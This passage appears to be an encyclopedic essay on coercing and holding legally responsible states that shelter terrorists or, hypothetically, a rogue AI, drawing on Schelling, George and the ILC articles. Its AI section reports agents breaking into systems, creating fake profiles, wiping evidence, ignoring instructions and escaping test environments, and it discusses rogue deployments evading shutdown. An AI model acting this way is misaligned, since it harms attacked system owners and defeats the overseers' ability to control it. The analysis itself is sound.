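# Demands, sanctions and force against states that shelter dangerous non-state actors

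## What governments want from a state that shelters a dangerous actor

Terrorist groups, fugitives and armed movements often live on the territory of a government that will not or cannot act against them. Foreign police and soldiers generally have no right to enter a sovereign state without its consent, so other governments try to make the host act. They ask, offer incentives, threaten, cut off money and sometimes bomb. Libya, Afghanistan and Pakistan have each been the target of such efforts, with very mixed results. In a newer version of the problem, a state might shelter an AI system that its makers can no longer stop.

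The *host state* is the state where the dangerous actor lives or operates, whether or not its government approves of the actor. The *sheltered actor* is the person, group or AI system that other states want stopped. A *coercing state* uses threats, penalties or force to change what the host state does.

### Hosts that support, tolerate or cannot stop the actor

Some states actively support a group. Iran, the standard example, armed, trained and at times directed the Lebanese group Hizballah as an instrument of its own policy. More commonly, states tolerate a group. The political scientist Daniel Byman (2005), in *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, counts a government as a passive supporter if it knowingly lets a group raise money, recruit or enjoy sanctuary without directly aiding it. His examples include several American allies and the United States, which tolerated fundraising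 for the Provisional Irish Republican Army. Other governments would act against the group if they could. Byman puts Somalia and Tajikistan in this category because their governments were far too weak to confront al-Qaeda.

A government's failure to act can help a dangerous group as much as active support. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, al-Qaeda recruited and raised money in Germany, drew on Saudi donors and planned operations in Malaysia. None of those governments sponsored it, and some were its bitter enemies. Byman judges that their inaction was at least as important to the plot as the haven in Afghanistan.

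It can be hard to tell whether a host is unwilling or unable to act, and hosts have an incentive to keep this unclear. A government that never builds a competent counterterrorism police, because it sympathises with the group or does not feel threatened, can truthfully say that it lacks the capacity to act. Byman still calls this passive support. A separate paper from Brookings, the Washington think tank, contrasts Yemen, which chose not to act, with Jordan, where terrorist cells operated despite a fierce campaign against them, though the two can look similar from outside. Byman's book on the subject uses a finer scale of six categories, including one for states that back a group in order to control or weaken it, according to *Deadly Connections*, the Middle East Forum's review of the book.

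Which tools might work depends on the kind of host. The leaders of a state that actively supports the group can decide to stop, so pressure on them is at least aimed at the right people. If the host merely tolerates the group, Byman expects military strikes to backfire because they anger the public, whose sympathies often explain the tolerance. He would first try embarrassing the government, which worked surprisingly well on Saudi Arabia after 2001, then symbolic economic penalties, and serious sanctions only if those fail. A host that lacks capacity needs training, equipment and intelligence, because penalties can't make a government carry out arrests when it has nobody to make them.

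### Surrender, expel, restrain, shut down

One demand is surrender, which means handing over a named person, usually for trial. It is the easiest demand to check and probably the most humiliating to meet. Expulsion is easier for the host to accept, but it moves the danger elsewhere. When Sudan made Osama bin Laden leave in 1996, he went to Afghanistan.

Restraint lets the actor stay where it is but obliges the host to keep it from attacking, recruiting or raising money. A host can agree to this quickly, but outsiders may need years to find out whether the host meant to comply. Shutting an actor down means ending its ability to operate at all. For a militant group, that involves closing its camps and breaking up the organisation, while for an AI system it involves cutting the power and deleting every copy.

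A demand has to match what the host state is willing and able to do. A government that uses a militant group against a neighbour might trade away one fugitive but refuse to dissolve the group. A weak government might be able to expel a man living openly in its capital but be unable to restrain fighters in a province it does not control.

### Why making a state act is harder than deterring it

"The Diplomacy of Violence," a chapter of the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something regardless of what its owner wants. Coercion uses the threat of harm to influence the owner's choices, and it succeeds best when the coercer never has to inflict that harm. Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A government can use it to raid a hideout, but not to carry out an extradition,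 which someone in the host government has to order and other people have to execute.

In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling coined the word *compellence* for threats or harm that make someone do something or stop doing it. Deterrence aims to keep them from starting. A demand that a host stop sheltering someone is compellence in nearly every respect, even though it may sound like a prohibition, because the sheltering is already under way and the host has to change course.

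Compelling a state to act is harder than deterring it. A deterring state can make its threat and wait, indefinitely if all goes well. A compelling state has to make the first move and often has to keep hurting the other side until it acts, so it needs a form of pressure that it can itself bear for that long. It also has to set a deadline that leaves the other side enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. And it must say how much is enough. A demand to "act against terrorists" doesn't do this, just as "go back", unlike "stop where you are", doesn't specify how far.

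Demands for lasting good behaviour also create a timing problem. In Schelling's example, a bombing campaign is supposed to last six weeks but end only once the enemy has been quiet for six months, which is impossible. The coercer then needs a pledge, some kind of hostage, or a threat that it can resume later. Demanding that a state restrain a militant group raises this problem, while demanding that it surrender a suspect mostly avoids it.

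Complying with a compellent threat is also more humiliating than being deterred, because others can see the state give in. Nobody can prove that a deterred state ever meant to attack, whereas the Soviet Union could hardly claim in 1962 that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Pressure can therefore make giving in more humiliating even as it makes holding out more harmful. For that reason, Schelling saw a case for sometimes making demands privately and a little vaguely, so that the other side could comply without seeming to submit.

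### The assurance that compliance will end the pressure

A threat gives its target a choice only if the target believes that giving in will spare it further punishment. "One more step and I shoot" also implies a promise not to shoot if the person stops. In deterrence, the target sees that promise kept every day that nobody shoots, but in compellence it has to take the promise on trust. A host government may well suspect that handing over one man will only bring a demand for the next.

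The political scientist Reid Pauly has written a book about this difficulty. Brown University's summary of the book, *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, often because targets expect punishment whether they comply or not. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat severe and believable also undermine the promise to hold back. Troops massed on a border, for example, are frightening partly because they might invade even if the target complies. The article *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of such promises to the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint, and a government cannot acquire that reputation in the middle of a crisis.

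### Coercive diplomacy

*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George and Simons's 1994 collection of case studies, uses a narrower term than Schelling's "compellence". Alexander George, who wrote the theoretical chapters, objected that Schelling's term doesn't distinguish defensive threats from blackmail and suggests that coercion relies on threats alone. He used *coercive diplomacy* to mean a demand backed by a threat, and often by an offer, meant to make an opponent stop or undo something without full-scale war. It can include limited force, but only enough to show that more would follow.

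A government that tries this has four things to settle:

- what to demand;
- whether to create urgency, and how;
- what punishment to threaten;
- whether to offer anything in return.

A full ultimatum combines a specific demand, a time limit and a threat. George also describes weaker versions. In a "gradual turning of the screw", the coercer announces that pressure will rise step by step but sets no deadline. In "try-and-see", the coercer takes one measure and waits for a reaction before deciding on another. Sanctions against host states have often resembled one of these weaker versions, whatever the officials who imposed them intended.

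George thinks the choice of demand matters most because it shapes how hard the target will resist. Small demands are easier to comply with, but a target that values what is demanded more than the coercer does will be more determined, and even a weaker state may then call a great power's bluff. His scale of demands runs from stopping an action, to reversing it, to changing the opponent's government. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, treat the step from policy change to regime change as the crucial threshold. This seems right for host states, because a government that believes the real aim is to remove it has little reason to give up the actor it shelters and may want to keep that actor as an ally.

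Jentleson and Whytock add further tests: the means should be proportionate to the demand, each side should understand which concession earns which reward, and refusal must have believable consequences. They also consider whether elites in the target state pass foreign pressure on to the leadership or block it. A sanction that enriches the ruler's friends through smuggling, for example, may put no pressure on the ruler.

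None of this makes success likely. Jentleson and Whytock cite the political scientists Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, who calculated that coercion succeeded 32 percent of the time across two sets of case studies. In every case, the United States was a coercer and the target was militarily weaker. The figure depends on which crises the researchers selected and what they counted as success, so it can't predict the outcome of the next case, but it does suggest that military superiority alone does little to ensure success.

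Libya is the one clear success among the main cases since the end of the Cold War, and Jentleson and Whytock rank it as the strongest success since the Cuban missile crisis.

| Host state and sheltered actor | Dates | Demand | Main tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya: two suspects in the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland | 1991–1999 | Surrender | UN sanctions, later an offer of trial in a neutral country | Libya handed over both men |
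| Afghanistan under the Taliban: Osama bin Laden | 1998–2001 | Surrender | Talks, UN sanctions, a final ultimatum | The Taliban refused; a US-led invasion followed |
| Afghanistan under the Taliban: al-Qaeda camps | August 1998 | Stop sheltering al-Qaeda | US cruise missiles | Bin Laden survived and stayed |
| Pakistan: Masood Azhar, leader of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed | 2009–2019 | Restrain | UN terrorism listing | The UN listed him after China lifted its objection; Pakistan did not surrender him |
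| Pakistan: bin Laden | May 2011 | None made | US raid without consent | US forces killed him |
| Pakistan: several militant groups | 2018–2022 | Restrain and prosecute | US aid cuts; the "grey list" of the Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body | Pakistan convicted some leaders and left the list; the groups survived |
| Pakistan: militant groups that attack India | 2019 and 2025 | Restrain | Indian air and missile strikes | Pakistan struck back; the groups survived |
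| Afghanistan: al-Qaeda | 2020–2022 | Restrain | A written Taliban promise in return for US withdrawal | The United States found and killed al-Qaeda's leader in Kabul |

### When the sheltered actor is an AI system

A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts on its own, against the wishes of those responsible for it, and that they can no longer stop. Policy documents more often speak of *loss of control*. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines this as situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Definitions differ, particularly on whether people could ever regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research,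 sort the possibilities by severity and persistence, from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction. Between these extremes lies "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, perhaps with great sacrifice. Pressure on a host state belongs in this middle range, where containment is still possible and there is still a government to talk to.

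A government would most likely host a rogue AI because it wants what the system can do. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as having become a strategic national asset, and a government short of such assets might take in a system that offered useful research, hacking or income. Another government might merely tolerate the system because the damage falls abroad and someone local earns rent on the chips. A third might not know the system was there, or might lack the engineers to find it. These are the same three kinds of host as before, and pressure would again fall on the host, because ministers and data-centre owners have plenty to lose. It is far from clear what a rogue AI would fear, and Schelling remarked that a threat of pure damage does not work on an unmanned vehicle.

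AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, have already broken into computer systems. On July 16, 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #78*). By late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had admitted break-ins too, according to *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model that had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. It also quoted a sceptic who thought "going rogue" was the wrong phrase for the Anthropic case, since those agents were doing what people had told them to do. The objection has some force as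 to motive, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the owner of an attacked system.

Surviving as a fugitive is still much harder for an AI agent than breaking into a computer. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, lists strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries as the agents' weak points. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that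 had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. On a smaller scale, Vermes recounts in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* how an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use certain software and then inserted code to erase the evidence.

That reassurance has two limits. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and those months have passed. The finding also depends on a company being able to search its own machines and switch them off. A system under a foreign government's protection would be searched only if the host allowed it, so it could get by with much less stealth than METR had in mind.

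As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to host a rogue AI. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reported in October that AI systems had broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that none had fully escaped.

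## Establishing the host state's legal responsibility

A government that wants another state to surrender, expel or restrain someone usually accuses that state of breaking international law. The accusation determines which penalties the government may lawfully impose, and it helps when the government asks allies and members of the UN Security Council to join in. A legal adviser therefore has to work out exactly what the host state has done wrong before the government makes its demand.

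The adviser will start with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without one. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. *Attribution* means treating the conduct of a person or group as the state's own. It differs from identifying who carried out an attack. Investigators can prove which group planted a bomb without showing that any state is responsible.

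States are not normally responsible for what private people do. An attack counts as an act of the state if the actor is an organ of the state, if the state directed or controlled the actor, or if the state later adopted what the actor did. Otherwise, the host may still have breached its own duty to stop the actor. This is a lesser charge, but it is much easier to prove against most hosts.

### Is the actor an organ of the state?

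Under Article 4, a state is responsible for whatever its organs do in their official capacity, and under Article 7 this includes acts that exceed their authority or defy orders. Domestic law usually settles who counts as an organ. Maddocks (2025) points out in *Iran and Its Proxies* that a decree by Ayatollah Khomeini made the Revolutionary Guard an organ of Iran in May 1979. She also gives a less obvious example from Iraq, where a collection of militias formed in 2014 to fight Islamic State and the government later made them part of its armed forces. Some of these militias are loyal to Iran and have fired rockets at American troops in defiance of the Iraqi government. If they did so in their official capacity, Iraq is responsible for the attacks.

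A group without any official status can still be a de facto organ of the state, but the International Court of Justice has made this very hard to prove. The group must depend completely on the state, and the state must actually use the resulting control across all the group's activities, so any real independence defeats the claim. Hizballah probably fails the test because it runs its own military operations, has other income and plays a large part in Lebanese politics. The Fatemiyoun Brigade, made up of Afghans whom Iran recruited, paid and commanded in Syria, comes closer to meeting it. The European Court of Human Rights is the only international court Maddocks knows of that has found an armed group to meet the standard. It did so in its rulings on the separatists in eastern Ukraine and their ties to Russia.

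Article 5 also makes a state responsible for the conduct of bodies that are not its organs but that its law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private company that guards prisoners. This rarely helps against a covert sponsor, because governments do not tend to pass laws authorising their secret militias. Maddocks thinks requiring such a law makes it too easy for them to avoid responsibility.

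### Did the state direct or control the attack?

Under Article 8, a state is responsible for conduct that a person or group carries out on its instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are simple in principle, but outsiders seldom get proof of them. One of the few examples comes from Nicaragua v. United States (1986), in which the International Court held the United States responsible for mines that Latin American agents had laid in Nicaraguan ports on the direct instructions of US officials.

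The same judgment is better known for its ruling on the contras, the rebels whom the United States funded, armed and trained. The Court rejected Nicaragua's argument that the United States was responsible for everything the contras did, including their abuses of civilians. Even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had *effective control* of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The United States was still responsible for its own support to the contras.

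In 1999 another court, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, proposed a looser test. It was hearing the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, and had to decide whether Yugoslavia's role in the Bosnian war made the war an international conflict. The tribunal thought *overall control* of an organised military group was enough. A state has overall control if it finances and equips the group and also helps to plan or supervise its military activity, even if it never orders a particular attack. The International Law Commission (2001) played down the clash between the two courts in its commentary. It noted that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide which laws of war applied, not whether a state was responsible.

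The International Court returned to the issue in its 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment and rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, because that test stretched the connection between state and group too far. Bosnian Serb forces had killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, but under the stricter test the Court did not treat the killings as Serbia's act. It found instead that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent the genocide, according to the press release *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007).

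Maddocks thinks the stricter test, effective control, misses much of the power states have over their proxies. If Iranian officers command an operation in which militiamen commit abuses, but do not control the abuses themselves, Iran may escape responsibility. She would say a state had control if it had enough authority over a group to direct its actions during an operation or order it to stop. Effective control isn't always harder to show, though, because it applies to a single operation, and a state that helped to run one attack by an otherwise independent group could meet it. Maddocks considers whether Iran did so in the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but doubts that the known evidence is sufficient. A host that merely shelters a group will usually meet neither test, since sheltering a group doesn't involve planning its operations.

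### Did the state adopt the conduct afterwards?

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct that was not previously attributable to it if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct. The leading case began in November 1979, when militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In 1980 the International Court found that Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy, but found no proof that the militants had been acting for Iran when they stormed it. After the takeover, Khomeini approved the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the deposed Shah. The Court treated the occupation from that point as Iran's own act and the militants as its agents.

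A state does not adopt an act merely by praising it. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, applies Article 11 to the October 7 attack and finds that neither the Palestinian Authority's silence nor the Iranian president's reported congratulations to Hamas would meet its test. The state must clearly identify itself with the act. In the Tehran hostages case, the wrong was also still going on, so the government could adopt it by deciding to prolong it. A host that applauds a finished bombing without claiming it has probably not made it an act of the state.

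Article 16 resembles accomplice liability in criminal law. It makes a state responsible for knowingly assisting a wrongful act, but only when it assists another state. On Maddocks's reading, Iran is therefore probably responsible under this rule for supplying drones that Russia used unlawfully, but not for arming the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, when they attack merchant ships. The International Court hinted in 2007 that the rule might extend to non-state groups by analogy, and Austria took that position in 2013 on arms for Syrian rebels. Maddocks thinks it is too early to call this settled law. She finds a better basis for responsibility in the Nicaragua judgment, under which a state that arms and trains a group for attacks abroad can itself violate the ban on the use of force, though a state that merely sends money does not.

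### Did the state breach its own duty?

Due diligence applies to the typical host state, which neither controls the actor it shelters nor adopts its conduct as its own. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in a channel that earlier sweeps had shown to be safe, and 45 officers and sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, but it could not prove so serious a charge, and the Court never established who had laid them. The Court still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody.

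The judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that Albania knew of the mines. Mines in a state's waters do not by themselves prove that the state knew of them. But the Court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence, because a state's exclusive control inside its borders can make direct proof impossible for a foreign victim. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and one of its batteries had fired towards British cruisers that May. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, in places only 500 metres from the shore, and naval experts concluded that a normal lookout must have noticed. Once the minefield became known, Albania protested about the British fleet but not about the mines, which would have been odd for a government that had just learned of a foreign minefield off its coast.

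In the judgment's most famous sentence, quoted in IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), the Court said that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. Albania therefore had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The Court found that Albania had time to send a warning, because two hours passed between a lookout's report of the ships and the first explosion.

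Lawyers call this a *due diligence* duty. It requires reasonable effort rather than success, so a weak government that tries to close a camp and fails may have broken no rule. The duty is heavier for a state with more influence over the group. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the judges measured Serbia's duty to prevent genocide by its "capacity to influence effectively" the people likely to commit it. That duty came from a treaty on genocide, but the reasoning is useful elsewhere. Maddocks proposes the same test for how much a state must do to make the groups it supports obey the laws of war.

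An adviser's first step is to make sure the host state knows about the group. A request that lists the location of a camp, the names of its leaders and the attacks they have launched gives the host information it can't later deny having received. The requesting state can also ask for something the host is clearly able to do, such as closing one office in the capital, so that the host can't easily blame a refusal on weakness.

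### What a breach permits without force

A wrongful act by the host, including a due diligence breach, allows the injured state to take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending an aviation agreement so that the host's airline loses its landing rights. Their only permitted purpose is to make the host comply, so they cannot serve as punishment. Under Articles 49 to 53 of the International Law Commission's text, the injured state must:

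- call on the host to meet its obligations;
- tell the host that it has decided on countermeasures, and offer to negotiate;
- keep the measures proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible;
- end them as soon as the host complies.

An injured state may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights before giving the host state the required notice. But countermeasures must never involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the protection of diplomats and embassies.

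These rules fit reasonably well with Schelling's advice that a coercer should say how much is enough. Under Article 43, the injured state may specify what the host should do to end the breach. A host that complies has a legal claim to relief, but it may still doubt that relief will come.

Many common penalties don't require showing that the host is legally responsible. A government can usually cut aid, refuse visas or recall its ambassador because it never owed the host those things. The Security Council can also impose sanctions without first finding the host responsible for an attack, as it did with Libya while Libya's own case was before the International Court of Justice. The law is less clear for the victim's allies. Under Article 54 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, states that were not themselves injured may take "lawful measures", but the Commission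 left open whether these include countermeasures. A coalition that wants to break its own treaties with the host therefore has a weaker legal case than the victim.

A host state's breach does not entitle the victim to enter its territory. Three weeks after the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 mines. Britain said it had to secure the evidence before someone removed it. The International Court of Justice accepted Albania's conduct as an extenuating circumstance but unanimously found that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It regarded the supposed right of intervention as part of a "policy of force" that had no place in international law.

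### When the injured state may use force

A state that wants to use force without the host's consent or the Security Council's authority needs a claim of self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". The attack must be grave, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Attributing a group's acts to the host is therefore never enough on its own, since a state can be responsible for conduct that falls far short of an armed attack.

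Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack, but the International Court has treated self-defence as a matter between states, notably in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory. Several of its judges disagreed. To decide when an attack by irregular fighters counts as an attack by a state, the Court uses the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression. It covers a state that sends armed bands to attack another, or has a "substantial involvement" in such an attack. In the Nicaragua case, the Court ruled that supplying weapons or logistical support did not count as an armed attack. Judge Jennings dissented, arguing that this let a state do almost anything short of attacking with its own troops without facing a lawful armed response.

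Tsagourias thinks the Court misread the definition. The drafters had replaced a narrower phrase, "open and active participation", and he argues that they meant the new wording to cover many forms of complicity, including toleration. On his reading, some hosts could become lawful targets without giving any orders. Israel relied on similar language when it attacked Iran in June 2025, telling the Security Council that Iran was substantially involved with terrorist organisations.

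#### The harbouring claim

After September 11, 2001, the United States claimed a right of self-defence against both al-Qaeda and the Taliban government that sheltered it. Other states were unusually receptive to this claim. The UN General Assembly called for holding accountable those responsible for "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the perpetrators, and foreign ministers of the Organization of American States declared such people equally complicit. Some lawyers concluded that a special rule of attribution had emerged, under which a terrorist group's attacks count as acts of the state that harbours it.

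A serious argument for such a rule is that a group can't easily train thousands of men without a safe place to do it, and a government that keeps providing one after a mass killing could choose to stop. But a state can be "accountable" without being a lawful target of war, and the rule would treat a government that ignores a group's attacks the same as one that orders them. According to Tsagourias, it remains unsettled whether the rule exists, and unclear whether the United States was relying on it or on substantial involvement. Later practice gives the rule little support, because states that have struck groups in Syria, Iraq or Lebanon have in most cases insisted that they were not attacking the host state.

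#### The unwilling or unable doctrine

Those states have more often relied, openly or by implication, on the *unwilling or unable* doctrine. Under this doctrine, the victim of an armed attack may use force against the responsible group on another state's territory if that state will not or cannot stop the group. The force is directed at the group, and the host state has to tolerate the intrusion. Tsagourias cites as examples the letters that the United States, Canada, Turkey, Australia, Germany, Belgium and Norway sent to the Security Council to justify action against Islamic State in Syria.

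Supporters start from the wording of Article 51, which refers to an armed attack without specifying who must carry it out. India took this view at an informal Security Council meeting in 2021, calling it irrelevant whether an attack came from a state. Germany's Constitutional Court had found in 2019 that it was at least tenable to read the article as covering attacks by non-state groups. Supporters also have an even stronger practical argument. If self-defence required attribution to a state, a country under repeated attack from a neighbour's territory could not lawfully use force there unless the neighbour was involved enough for the attacks to be attributed to it.

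Mexico argued against the "unwilling or unable" doctrine in 2021, saying that the drafters of Article 51 had deliberately chosen narrow wording that does not include it. Tsagourias also cites Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam in support of his view that the doctrine's status is unsettled, and Syria and Lebanon have repeatedly protested against strikes on their soil. The best objection is that, in practice, the state that wants to bomb decides for itself whether the doctrine applies, because there is no agreement on what "unwilling" and "unable" mean or how much evidence is needed. Governments have also been inconsistent. Iran struck Kurdish groups in Iraq after complaining that Baghdad could not control them, yet it condemned American and British strikes on the Houthis as a violation of Yemen's sovereignty.

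The "unable or unwilling" doctrine also has an odd result for weak states. A government that makes every reasonable effort against a group breaches no duty, so its neighbours may not take even peaceful countermeasures against it, but the doctrine still allows them to bomb its territory if it is unable to stop the group.

The principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012 give the host more of a role. A host that refuses a reasonable and effective plan of action counts as unwilling, and the victim no longer needs its consent. The United States, Britain and Australia have acknowledged the principles, but few other states have. The principles at least let an adviser offer the host a plan and record its answer before recommending force. Tsagourias complains that they give no legal reason why consent stops mattering.

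His own solution is to treat an armed attack as a fact, whoever commits it, and to direct self-defence at the attacker. He treats the intrusion on the host's sovereignty as a side effect, which he would excuse under Article 21, the Commission's rule on lawful self-defence. This is tidier than the unwilling or unable doctrine, but it depends on a disputed step. Article 21 clearly covers relations between attacker and defender, but the Commission left open its effect on third states, and his theory makes the host a third state. The unwilling or unable test also seems likely to return through the requirement of necessity, because bombing a camp is hard to call necessary if the local police are willing and able to close it.

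| What the adviser can show | Countermeasures against the host | Force in self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was the host's own act | Yes | Against the host, if the attack was grave enough |
| The host armed or trained the group | Yes | Against the host only if this was "substantial involvement"; the International Court says supplying arms is not |
| The host knew of the group and did not make a reasonable effort | Yes | Against the group, on the disputed "unwilling" argument |
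| The host made a reasonable effort and failed | No | Against the group, on the disputed "unable" argument |

### A host that provides land and ignores requests

Suppose a government lets an armed group use an old army base near its border but gives the group no orders, weapons or money. A neighbouring country sends the government three notes asking it to close the base and gets no reply. The group then raids the neighbouring country and kills dozens of people. The government makes no comment on the raid.

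The group is not an organ of the host state, because no law makes it one and it could carry on elsewhere. The government did not have effective control of the raid, since no official had a part in it. It also lacks overall control of the group, which would require it to help plan or supervise the group's military activity. Its power to evict the group gives it leverage but does not amount to command. Nor has the government adopted the raid by staying silent. Article 16 does not apply because the group is not a state. Lending a base without weapons or training falls short of what the International Court of Justice called a use of force in the Nicaragua case. A lawyer could still argue that it is a use of force, because the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations also condemns acquiescence in organised terrorist activity on a state's own territory.

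The due diligence claim is strong because the government chose to provide the base, the three notes show that it knew what was happening there, and it could easily have withdrawn its permission. The neighbour may demand that the government close the base and, if it refuses, suspend treaty obligations towards it. The neighbour could justify force against the base only under the unwilling or unable doctrine, and many states would protest. To justify force against the government itself, it would need the harbouring claim or Tsagourias's broad reading of substantial involvement.

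Small changes in the facts would alter the answer. If army officers began helping to plan the group's operations in general, the neighbour could argue that the state had overall control of the group, though the International Court of Justice would probably reject the argument. If the neighbour could prove that a minister had ordered the raid, the raid would be the state's own act under Article 8, and the neighbour could then claim self-defence against the government if the raid was grave enough.

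### Applying the tests to a rogue AI

An adviser dealing with a rogue AI would begin with the same Articles. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's guide *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) applies them to hacking by actors ranging from state organs to groups under a state's direction or control. The rule on direction and control may not cover an AI, however, because it refers to a "person or group of persons". In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta argues that these words, like "organ" and "entity" elsewhere in the Articles, mean human beings, because the Commission based attribution on human conduct. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee has suggested that "organ" or "entity" could include an AI system to which a state delegates authority. Gupta considers this a proposal for new law, and he notes that Magdalena Pacholska, who also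 favours treating fully autonomous systems in this way, admits that it is one.

The gap hardly matters if officials use the system deliberately. When an intelligence officer tells an AI to break into a foreign power grid, the officer's conduct is the state's under Article 4, and the AI is a tool. Scholars disagree about systems that go beyond their instructions. According to Gupta, Bérénice Boutin, who wrote *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, would not hold the state responsible when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. Paola Gaeta would, because a state agent deployed the system. Even Gaeta's argument would not cover a host state that never deployed it. For example, a rogue AI might escape from a company in one country and run on rented machines in another, whose government had no part in its release.

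Responsibility may be easier to establish through adoption, because Article 11 refers only to "conduct", whereas Article 8 mentions a person. If a government announced that a rogue system was now working for the nation and that its intrusions would continue, an injured state could compare the announcement to Khomeini's decision to keep the hostages. Gupta's view that the Articles concern only human conduct would count against this argument, and no court has ruled on the question.

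A government that supplies compute, meaning the chips and electricity that the system runs on, could switch the machines off. If it never uses that power to steer the system, it has probably only tolerated or assisted the system, not controlled it. Supplying compute resembles the support that the contras received, which the International Court found insufficient for control. Compute is arguably more important than money or weapons, because the system stops without it, but the Court's test for an organ requires both complete dependence and actual use of the resulting control. A system with copies in other countries would not depend completely on one host.

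The ability to shut off a data centre's power also makes a due diligence breach much easier to prove. If a state's duty grows with its capacity to influence events, a government that can cut the power to a known data centre has little excuse for leaving it on. Knowledge will be harder to establish. In the Corfu case, lookouts must have seen the minelayers, and the victim in a modern case might similarly argue that a grid operator must have noticed a large cluster of chips. A few rented servers would go unnoticed, so the victim would first have to supply addresses and technical evidence.

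After receiving them, a diligent host would at least investigate, disconnect the machines and look for other copies. It should also warn likely victims, as Albania should have warned the ships, and preserve the logs that would show where the system had gone. Verfassungsblog's essay says the host might argue in its defence that it had made its best efforts, that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do, or that events were beyond its control. Gupta thinks these defences may well succeed, but that the state would at least have to show that it had regulations in place. Another weakness in the legal case is that the established rule against cross-border harm largely concerns physical consequences, and its application to purely digital damage is unsettled.

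Force would again require an armed attack. If Tsagourias is right that an attack is a fact regardless of its author, it should not matter that the author is software. Stealing data or computing time would fall well short of an armed attack, but shutting down hospitals or causing explosions might qualify. Austria's 2024 position paper on cyber activities includes a host's inability to stop an attack in its definition of an armed attack by a non-state actor, but Tsagourias points out that the paper leaves unclear whether the victim may then strike the actor or the host. The two are hard to separate when the actor is a rogue AI, because the machines it runs on may belong to the host government or to a local company with other customers.

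## Making a demand: the Taliban and bin Laden

The United States tried for five years to make the Taliban give up Osama bin Laden, and failed. The Taliban are an Islamist movement that captured Kabul in September 1996 with Pakistan's support. Bin Laden, the Saudi leader of al-Qaeda, had arrived in Afghanistan from Sudan earlier that year, backed by a non-Taliban local council in Jalalabad. When the Taliban took Jalalabad, he became their guest, and he later built ties with their supreme leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar.

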